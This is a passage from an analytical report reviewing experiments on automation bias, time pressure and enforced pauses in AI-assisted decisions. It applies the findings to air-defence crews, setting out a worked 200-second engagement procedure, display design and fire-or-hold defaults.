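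If the attention account is right, a short deadline should increase reliance on automation because it leaves less time to look elsewhere. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, tested this with Boussemart and other colleagues in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants used software to help match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Under time pressure they used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. This result only partly supports the idea that hurried people defer to automation, because people can use it more often without accepting its wrong advice.

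### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task much closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

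People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about what it can do, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

However, these rates include every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad, so the 16% could reflect healthy scepticism or stubbornness. That figure is also based on few people, because about three-quarters of participants scored below a third of the maximum on the scale of AI background. The experiment does not isolate the effect of time either. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

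Taking advice was reasonable for many of these participants. They identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when they would have scored 50% by guessing at random, and they had no way of knowing that the advice was no better.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the members of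 the public 18.2%.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public survey dates from 2022, and people's experience of AI changed a great deal in the next three years. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference.

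According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a bigger problem than blind trust. But the number of cases suggests a different reading. AI advice appeared in eight of every 18 rounds on average, so 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each would have received it about 524 times:

236 × 5 × 8 ÷ 18 = 524

The analysis covers 516 cases, so it seems to include those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was right and matched the AI's had no reason to change it, but would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

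Participants in both surveys gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which is one of the cognitive forcing functions described earlier. The Patriot crews of 2003 saw the computer's label first. The low rate among cadets may be partly due to answering before they saw the advice, and might be higher on a display that shows the machine's answer first.

### What a countdown changes

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical experiment that varied time pressure directly. In it, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. They judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about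 half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the rest.

Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common.

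The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but modest change. In the cases where wrong advice overturned a right answer, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. It could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

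The researchers also warn that they may have had too few cases to detect a change in how often the experts followed wrong advice, and that the experts may have worked less carefully than they would on real patients. They add that explanations on the screen may have raised trust in the AI, and that pathologists usually hurry because of a heavy caseload, not a countdown. That last objection matters less for air defence, where an approaching missile does impose a countdown.

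AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts whose estimates crossed the 25% line with the AI corrected 29 wrong judgements and abandoned 38 right ones. An aid can therefore improve average accuracy and still worsen a yes-or-no decision based on the same estimates. Some of these changes might have happened without AI, since people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart. No group repeated the task unaided to show how many.

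Earlier research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. This is possibly because reading and weighing advice takes time, so people in a hurry may either accept it unchecked or ignore it. Which they do could depend on how quickly they can read the display and how long it takes to check the advice.

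The error rates in these experiments are not directly comparable, because the researchers divided by different totals:

| Study | Participants | Time limit | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | 10 seconds for gauge events | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young adults | 10 or 7 seconds | 18% of cases with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 10 or 7 seconds | 8% of cases with wrong advice |
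| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | None or 10 seconds | 7% of all judgements made with AI |

The pathologists' rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the AI was wrong. The students' rate is probably so high partly because they were also trying to keep up with a joystick task and did not have to commit to their own answer first.

### After too many false alarms

People can also ignore advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the goal as relying on AI when it is correct and not when it is wrong, which requires people to tell the two apart. Frequent false alarms can lead them to stop trying, so that they respond late to the next alarm or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

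In the earlier worked example, only about 20% of the classifier's alarms were right. Suppose an operator who has learned this acts on one alarm in five, chosen by habit alone. The operator would ignore four out of five real attacks and still act on a fifth of the false alarms. The operator is right to doubt each alarm, but the doubt is useful only if it leads the operator to check whether the alarm is real.

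This effect can defeat an attempt to make a warning system more sensitive. In another earlier example, lowering the alert threshold from 80 to 60 raised the number of hostile tracks detected from 70 to 90 in every 100, at the price of five times as many false alarms. If the extra false alarms reduced the share of real alerts that operators acted on from 95% to 70%, the number of attacks they responded to would fall:

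- Threshold at 80: 70 × 0.95 = 66.5
- Threshold at 60: 90 × 0.70 = 63

The response rates are invented, but they show that designers have to count the operators' reactions as well as the software's errors.

The experiments above provide more evidence about misplaced trust than about this kind of distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. The Patriot crew that saw 15 supposed missiles in 2003 and did nothing is a combat example, though its distrust happened to be correct.

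Some distrust is useful. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka at one point draws the opposite conclusion, but the correlations in Skitka's own table are negative.) Suspicion may have led these students to check the gauges, or checking the gauges may have shown them how often the aid was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A crew may therefore be least prepared for a failure when its system almost never fails. This research doesn't establish how many errors keep a crew alert and how many lead it to ignore the system.

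### Would a trained crew do the same?

Most people in these experiments had little in common with a missile crew. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and most concerned education, business or leisure. The West Point cadets were future officers, but they answered a voluntary survey for a little course credit.

Training and experience probably reduce the problem without removing it. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Relying less on advice could also lead them to reject good advice. But nearly all the pilots acted on the false fire warning, and in their earlier report comparing Patriot with Aegis, Kahn and colleagues concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. In the simulator tests that followed the *Vincennes* shootdown,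 experienced Navy teams also held on to a first assessment despite new information. Hawley (2017), writing for the Washington research institute CNAS, drew on decades of work on Patriot to argue that the pitfalls of older automation apply directly to newer systems.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to combat, where they could be higher or lower. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so following an instruction that contradicted the gauges was plainly a mistake. A crew rarely has such a reliable instrument. Its other evidence may be weak, late or wrong, so the computer's label is harder to reject, and accepting it is sometimes sensible. Wrong labels may be even harder to reject when they come from learned systems, whose errors often look plausible, as Kahn and colleagues note in the cadet study.

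The frequency of errors was also unusual. The advice about aircraft was wrong half the time, and the students' aid failed on 12 events in about an hour. A military system may go weeks without a visible mistake, which would tend to build trust, or produce false tracks every day, which would tend to destroy it.

Danger is the hardest difference to assess. Fear of killing friends might make a crew check more carefully, while fear of being killed might make it fire sooner. Surveys and simulators can't reproduce either fear. Volunteers also decide how far to trust the aid, whereas an armed force may train its crews to trust it, as the Army did with Patriot. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell people to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's bias.

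Armed forces could get better figures from their own exercises. Instructors would insert wrong labels and unflagged attackers among ordinary tracks, vary the time available, and count how often crews act on the wrong labels or miss the attackers. They would also need to include correctly labelled simulated attacks after a run of false alarms, because otherwise a crew that rejected every label would appear to have perfect judgement.

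## Do enforced pauses and extra steps improve decisions made with AI?

People reject more of an AI's wrong advice if something makes them think before they accept it. Several experiments support this, but few show that people then make better decisions overall, and none put lives at stake.

Researchers have mainly tried delaying the AI's advice, making users decide before seeing it, giving it only on request, and asking users to confirm their choice. Many such steps are called cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

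### The first tests

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead apply a general opinion of the AI to everything it suggests. An interruption might make people examine each case.

In one online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. In some rounds participants saw its suggestion at once. In others they first had to wait 30 seconds while a "processing" message was displayed, give their own answer, or click a button. Some rounds had no AI.

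The results for picking out the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on the same questions, and the steps undid a little less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. The effects of the wait, the button and the request for a first answer did not differ significantly.

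The 49% also suggests a limit to how much such steps can help. People can reject wrong advice only if they know or can see something that contradicts it, and these participants could see the plate. The officers who saw a false missile track in 2003 may have had nothing on their screens that contradicted it.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, tested the effect of a delay alone. Participants made simple visual judgements with help from an algorithm that answered quickly or slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports that people followed a good algorithm more when it was slow, and a bad one somewhat less. Some told interviewers that they had spent the wait comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Reliance moved in the right direction in both cases,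 which is better than a general increase in distrust. However, the effect seems to have been weaker for bad algorithms, the case that matters more for preventing a wrongful shot.

### Less reliance is not the same as better judgement

An extra step can make people rely less on AI advice, help them reject wrong advice, or improve their final decisions. It can have any one of these effects without the others.

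Reducing reliance on AI can make decisions less accurate. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which concern for how others saw them made participants follow an AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. They knew the AI's advice was 85% accurate, but overruled it in favour of their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time.

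To get better at rejecting wrong advice, people must be able to tell it apart from right advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates this ability from a person's general readiness to say yes. It found that recommendations made users readier to say yes but no better at telling the cases apart. Experts were better at telling cases apart than novices, but their readiness to say yes shifted just as much. A pause could make people less ready to say yes without improving their judgement, which would be like raising an alert threshold.

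Extra steps improve final decisions only if people gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. Buçinca and colleagues' published averages imply that, in every 100 questions, the extra steps added about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. Overall, people answered 57% of questions correctly with the extra steps and 56% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

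That near balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier worked example, four alarms in five were false. If the same rates applied to 100 of those alarms, the extra steps would add about 15 correct decisions and lose one:

- Gained on false alarms: 80 × (0.27 − 0.08) = 15.2
- Lost on real threats: 20 × (0.72 − 0.67) = 1.0

When the AI was right, the implied share of correct answers was 0.72 without an extra step and 0.67 with one. A real crew would soon stop trusting such a system, so these rates would not carry over exactly. But the same step could be nearly worthless with one system and valuable with another.

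### A wait before the advice, or after it

Most people may not use a wait before AI advice for its intended purpose, which is to form their own view and then compare it with the AI's. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

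The delay also improved people's opinion of the answers, although the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". The experiment measured opinions, not the accuracy of decisions, and nobody was under time pressure. Still, the result raises the possibility that a "processing" message would make a crew trust a wrong label more.

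An earlier study, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), found almost the opposite. It explains that people see slowness as effort in both humans and machines, but take effort as a sign of quality only in humans, because they expect prediction to be hard for humans and easy for algorithms. The two results could both be right if people think that writing good advice is hard for a machine but prediction is easy. Either way, the wait changes people's trust for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is correct.

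A pause after the AI's advice is closer to a launch control that stays locked once a recommendation appears. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested such a pause with groups of 30 people answering science questions. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time.

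Whenever trust rose above 8, one group had to consider the advice for 10 seconds before choosing. This reduced misplaced reliance and improved accuracy. When trust fell below 5, another group waited 10 seconds for the advice while seeing a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help. Because the two delays were meant to correct opposite problems, too much trust and too little, the experiment does not prove that a pause works better after the advice than before it. Participants had also already committed to an answer, and they learned the correct one after every question, which a missile crew rarely does.

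### Deciding first under time pressure

Making users decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this still works when people are in a hurry. Its experiments come closest to a warning crew's situation.

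Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each patient, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to choose one of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a second acceptable one scored 0.5, and the rest scored 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could easily check.

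One group saw the advice with the puzzle. Another answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group never had advice. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each patient. The patient timer's text turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, but people could keep working after that.

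The first experiment gave 159 people four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. It produced only limited evidence, because people who had once worked against the timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared. This may matter for training, since a crew that always practises at top speed might not slow down when it has time. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them:

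| | Score, no timers | Seconds per patient | Followed flawed advice | Score, timers | Seconds per patient | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own decision first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Flawed advice here means advice that recommends anything except the best medicine. Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first followed flawed advice significantly more often than those who decided first, but the groups' scores still did not differ significantly.

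Part of the explanation is that the advice was flawed for 40% of patients, so following flawed advice 15 percentage points less often changed the answer for only about six patients in every 100. Half of the flawed recommendations also earned half marks, and some of the answers that replaced them were presumably wrong too.

Deciding first took 14 seconds longer per patient, about a third more time. At the average speeds in the table, people who saw the advice first would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while people who decided first would treat about 22 patients and score about 17 points. A battery with a queue of contacts would face the same problem. A battery with a single contact and 90 seconds to spare could spend the extra 14 seconds, but these results give little reason to expect a better decision on average.

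The average may hide a benefit for some people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who often followed flawed advice and those who seldom did, a habit that stayed fairly stable through the session. On hard, timed puzzles, the frequent followers' accuracy was 70% when they decided before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others were about as accurate either way and usually faster when the advice came first. This suggests reserving the step of deciding first for hard cases and for people who rely too much on the AI. But the comparison was exploratory and used only part of a group of about 45 people.

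Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied less on the AI. A crew that records its own judgement and then has only a few seconds to look at the AI's might therefore ignore good advice.

Deciding first may also have a larger benefit than the puzzle results suggest. The puzzles were new to everyone and needed careful reasoning, so participants may already have been thinking hard. A forcing step has more to correct when people act out of habit.

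### Advice only on request

People may pay more attention to advice they ask for, and unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea can provoke resistance. The most direct evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who tested a button for requesting the AI's advice. It worked about as well as making people wait for the advice or give their own answer first.

In a later experiment, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026, *It Matters How You Say It*) asked 98 people to judge whether factual claims were true, and let them press such a button for advice after giving a first answer. They pressed it in 77.1% of 3,875 trials. Nobody received advice automatically, so the experiment can't show whether having to ask improved decisions. But it suggests that people would still get advice on most decisions if they had to ask for it.

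Making advice scarcer may also make it more persuasive. Without timers, participants in the alien experiment who saw advice first on only some puzzles followed flawed advice more often than those who saw it first on every puzzle. This difference disappeared with timers.

A warning system has to issue alerts unprompted, because operators cannot ask about a contact they have not noticed. Designers could withhold only the classification or the recommendation until the operator requests it.

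### Asking for confirmation

Confirmation requests are meant to interrupt automatic responses and give users a moment to catch mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks among the ways to slow users down and reduce their reliance on AI. But in *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 22.9 percentage points.

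In that test, software made 480,000 simulated decisions using records of 276 real interviews, and no clinicians took part. For each case, the program chose at random whether to accept the AI's estimate, change it or defer the decision, using probabilities that the researchers had set. Accepting took one click, while overriding the AI required an extra step. To represent the burden of that step, the program turned an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability fell below a set level. The rise in acceptance therefore follows from the program's rules and is not new evidence of how people behave.

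Cenacchi and colleagues describe the step as a guardrail that improves safety, but their main results measure how often the simulated clinicians accepted the AI's estimate, not how often it was right. They warn readers not to mistake gains in a simulation for benefits to patients. Their claim that the step adds almost no time is no more informative, because 95% of the simulated decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to read and consider a prompt.

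The simulation does illustrate why the position of the extra step matters. A launch console that required a reason for rejecting a "hostile" label but not for accepting it would make firing the easier choice. Cenacchi and colleagues also cite evidence from real hospitals, where asking doctors to justify exceptions put the extra effort on the riskier choice and reduced inappropriate prescribing.

Prompting users to think harder may not be enough either. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice, including reflective questions that encouraged users to challenge its reasoning. Users given these questions still tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

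### Annoyance, habituation and workarounds

Extra steps can make a system less popular even when they help. Participants in the meal experiment rated the designs with extra steps as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A military buyer who asked operators which display they preferred might therefore reject the one that would help them most when the AI was wrong.

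The benefit was also larger for participants who enjoy demanding mental work. On questions where the AI was wrong, their share of answers with both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%. For the others it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Habituation means people stop responding to a step they encounter too often. Srinivasan and Thomason found signs of it with a different intervention, a short note on why the AI might be wrong. The note reduced misplaced reliance when it appeared only at moments of high trust, but worked less well when it appeared every time. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw the note did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw it. The researchers suspect that users stopped reading it closely. Each session had only 30 questions, whereas a radar operator may see thousands of tracks.

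Pausing only when people trust the AI too much could limit habituation, but the system would need to detect that excess trust. In the experiment, participants reported their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's recent interactions with the AI, but their methods were poor at detecting when it was very high or very low.

Extra steps also risk encouraging workarounds. Cenacchi and colleagues cite hospital research in which "hard stops", which block a doctor from continuing, often led doctors to find unsafe ways around them. Frequent alerts also led doctors to ignore or override warnings unsafely. An operator who must record a judgement before seeing the computer's label could enter anything just to reveal it.

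The laboratory experiments are weak evidence of how often people would click through an extra step without thinking, because the researchers excluded the participants most likely to do so. Swaroop and colleagues excluded anyone who answered three or more puzzles in under three seconds. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of 260 participants because they mostly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. These exclusions make sense for studying how people think.

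### No test with comparable stakes

None of these studies tests a pause of seconds to minutes before a decision with lethal or comparable consequences. In the meal and alien experiments, participants could earn at most a $3 bonus for doing well. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested doctors, but with invented patients and with explanations instead of pauses. The Navy's simulator trials after the *Vincennes* shootdown used experienced teams but tested a display rather than a pause.

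Buçinca and colleagues are somewhat confident that their findings apply more widely, because experts making critical decisions also take mental shortcuts. This is a fair reason to expect extra steps to help a crew reject some wrong labels, but not to expect the same percentages. Swaroop and colleagues are more cautious, noting that earlier work found experts behaving much like online volunteers, but nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

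Crews also work in teams, while most of this research concerns one person using one AI. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, doubt that the results transfer directly to organisations where several people share a decision. They warn that forced waits and similar steps may be ineffective or harmful when time is critical.

In the experiments with waits, people received no new evidence about the case while they waited, except the AI's advice. These experiments therefore measure what people gain from thinking longer about the evidence they already have, not from making a further check.

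## How should a warning system use its few minutes?

A crew should spend most of its spare time getting new evidence, because thinking longer about existing evidence brought little overall gain in experiments with forced pauses. The procedure below illustrates one way to do this. Its timings are invented, and nobody should rely on it without the tests described at the end.

### A 200-second procedure

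Return to the coastal battery. A contact 30 miles away is closing at 6 miles a minute, and the last useful launch comes 200 seconds later, when it is 10 miles away. This time the radar picked it up slightly farther out, so the computer already has a reliable track when the clock starts. Carrying out a firing order takes 20 seconds, which leaves 180 for everything else:

| Seconds | Distance at the end (miles) | Step |
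|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 28.5 | The operator records a classification before seeing the computer's |
| 15–90 | 21 | The crew queries sources that do not share the battery's radar or software |
| 90–130 | 17 | An officer at another site looks for a reason to object |
| 130–180 | 12 | The commander decides |
| 180–200 | 10 | The crew carries out the order |

Automatic queries, such as identification friend or foe (IFF), go out at second 0 because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Meanwhile, the crew prepares a launcher, which stays locked until the commander gives a separate order to fire. The times are upper limits, so the commander can decide as soon as the evidence is clear.

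Suppose first that the computer labels a friendly jet with a broken transponder as hostile. With the error rates used earlier, such an alarm is right about 20% of the time. The jet does not answer the IFF query. Because the battery's own IFF equipment is working, the silence raises the estimated chance that the jet is hostile to 83%, as in the *Gettysburg* example.

At second 60 the crew reaches a military air controller, who is expecting a jet on that route. The controller tells the pilot to turn, and by second 80 the radar shows the contact turning. Suppose that 60% of friends would pass this test but only 1% of attackers. The odds that the contact is hostile fall from about 5 to 1 to

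4.95 × (0.01 ÷ 0.60) = 0.08 to 1

which is a chance of about 8%. The officer at the other site objects to firing, and the commander holds fire. The crew keeps tracking the jet and notes the broken transponder for the next watch.

The crew was right to wait for the controller at 83%, but only because the wait was safe: the answer arrived 100 seconds before the commander had to decide. If a missed attack is five times as bad as a wrongful shot, waiting makes sense only if it has less than about a 1.4% chance of ruining the interception.

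Now suppose the contact is a slow cruise missile on the same path. It does not answer the IFF query either. The controller expects nobody there, and the contact ignores the instruction to turn. This raises the chance of an attack only to 92%, because 40% of friends would fail the same test. At second 90, an infrared camera at another site shows a missile-sized object. If attackers are 20 times as likely as friends to look like this, the chance rises above 99%.

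The second officer has no objection, and the commander orders a launch at second 110. The interceptor leaves at second 130 and reaches the missile 34 seconds later, 13.6 miles out. If it misses, the crew has 16 seconds to notice and order a second launch, which would have been impossible if the commander had used all 180 seconds to decide on the first.

### When to pause and what to show

The crew should delay only if the contact is ambiguous and a check can still report in time. One way to detect ambiguity is to use the software's own uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse this idea for lending and criminal justice. The software always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag when a measure called entropy passes a threshold. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, entropy is

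−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the software is certain and 1 when it puts the chance of an attack at 50%. Entropy alone would be a poor trigger for a check before firing, because it ignores how bad each error would be. In one of the earlier examples, waiting was the best option when the chance of an attack was between 1.2% and 50%. The crew should therefore fire at a contact with a 60% chance of being an attack, even though the entropy is 0.97, but a check is worthwhile at 2%, where the entropy is only 0.14. Designers should base the trigger on whether a check could change the decision.

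This rule fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong label, because the pause never starts. So the system should also pause, if there is time, when the operator's recorded classification contradicts the software's label.

The evidence for having operators record their own classification before seeing the AI's is mixed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to examine a case beforehand. Having enough time after the AI's input reduced blind acceptance, so the procedure leaves time both before and after it. But *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports a finding by Qin and colleagues that early access to a language model helped critical thinking under time pressure and could harm it when people had plenty of time. Their task was not target identification, but the result is a reason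 to keep the human-only step short. Operators should be able to enter "don't know" so they don't have to defend a guess. If the whole window is under a minute, the crew should probably skip the step.

The display should show how much time is left for each action. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes a post-*Vincennes* Navy display that did this with bars on a distance scale. Each bar marked the earliest and latest points at which an action would work, and a pointer showed where the contact was. Most of the errors in the designers' earlier experiments were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures, and they wanted the display to prevent these. The same bars could show the latest useful moment to start each check. The crew also needs to see, beside each bar, whether the check is working, as the *Gettysburg* case showed.

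A countdown becomes wrong if the contact speeds up. If this contact doubled its speed at second 90, when it is 21 miles away, the last launch point would move out to 12 miles. The crew would then have 45 seconds until the last useful launch instead of 110, and could spend only 25 of them deciding. The display should also show the time left if the contact accelerates.

Before the commander decides, the screen should show the strongest evidence against the contact's current label. Morrison and colleagues explain that the assumptions listed beside this evidence in the Navy's display could also suggest what to check next. For example, if labeling a contact a threat means assuming that it carries a weapon, a friendly aircraft could go and look. But officers in their trial found the text-heavy panels harder to use, so one line such as "climbing for the last 60 seconds" is probably better than a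 full list. The display must also be able to show that there is no contrary evidence. If it always shows an objection, crews will stop reading the line, or a weak objection will delay a shot at a real missile.

Preparing to fire and firing need separate controls, because in 2003 bringing a Patriot launcher to ready also allowed it to fire. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires displays to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. On a launch console, that means stating what the next button press will do. Separate controls still fail if the crew doesn't know the launcher is in automatic mode, so the console must show the mode beside the launcher's status.

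Finally, the crew needs a working way to cancel. In the missile example, the interceptor flies for 34 seconds. If the controller called at second 140 to say that the contact was friendly, the crew would have 24 seconds to stop the interceptor. They would need the authority and the radio circuit discussed in the *Gettysburg* case, as well as an interceptor that can be cancelled in flight. A cancel order sent through the faulty equipment may never arrive, and an enemy who could forge one could stop the battery's interceptors. Crews should therefore test the route at the start of each watch and authenticate the orders they receive.

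### When time runs out

If the commander has not decided by second 180, the system either fires or holds. Everybody should know which before the countdown starts.

The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The rule is sensible for a weapon that has already begun an engagement, but it does not cover what should happen when a crew has not decided. Asking for input does not help if the commander is cut off or overwhelmed. Just Security described an update of the directive as pending in July 2026, so the wording may change.

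The better default depends on what the crew is defending and on what it might hit by mistake. Counting only lives, a ship that might lose 37 sailors, as the *Stark* did, should fire on an undecided contact that might be an airliner with 290 people aboard only if the chance of an attack is above

290 ÷ (290 + 37) = 89%

If the only friendly aircraft nearby are two-seat jets, the figure is

2 ÷ (2 + 37) = 5%

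These calculations leave out the loss of the ship, any later attacks and the political consequences of either error. A missile could also kill many more than 37 people. But the calculations show that a ship's default may need to change from day to day.

| What the crew is defending | Default when time runs out | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed vehicle or an empty site | Hold | A wrongful shot could kill people to save equipment |
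| A city under airline routes, against aircraft | Hold | The contact may well be an airliner |
| A crowded ship or base, against missiles, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | Fire | Few harmless objects are present, and many people could die |
| Nuclear forces | Hold | Nobody can recall a missile, and surviving forces can still retaliate |

American policy partly follows this division. A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. But it also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, where the argument for firing by default is much weaker.

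Firing by default is dangerous if the computer's label alone can trigger it, as happened in 2003 when a computer labeled a friendly jet a "ballistic missile". A person should therefore have to turn this default on, for a particular area and a limited time, after which the system returns to holding fire unless someone renews it. An attacker can exploit a hold-fire default by jamming communications, so a crew that loses contact with headquarters needs authority to decide for itself whether to fire.

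### Confidence scores from learned systems

The rules so far would also apply to handwritten software. Systems that learn from data add problems, and the most immediate is the confidence score.

Software is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 60% of the predictions it makes with 0.6 confidence should be correct (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), calibration deteriorates faster than accuracy when conditions change. A classifier may therefore still choose the right label fairly often after its scores have become misleading.

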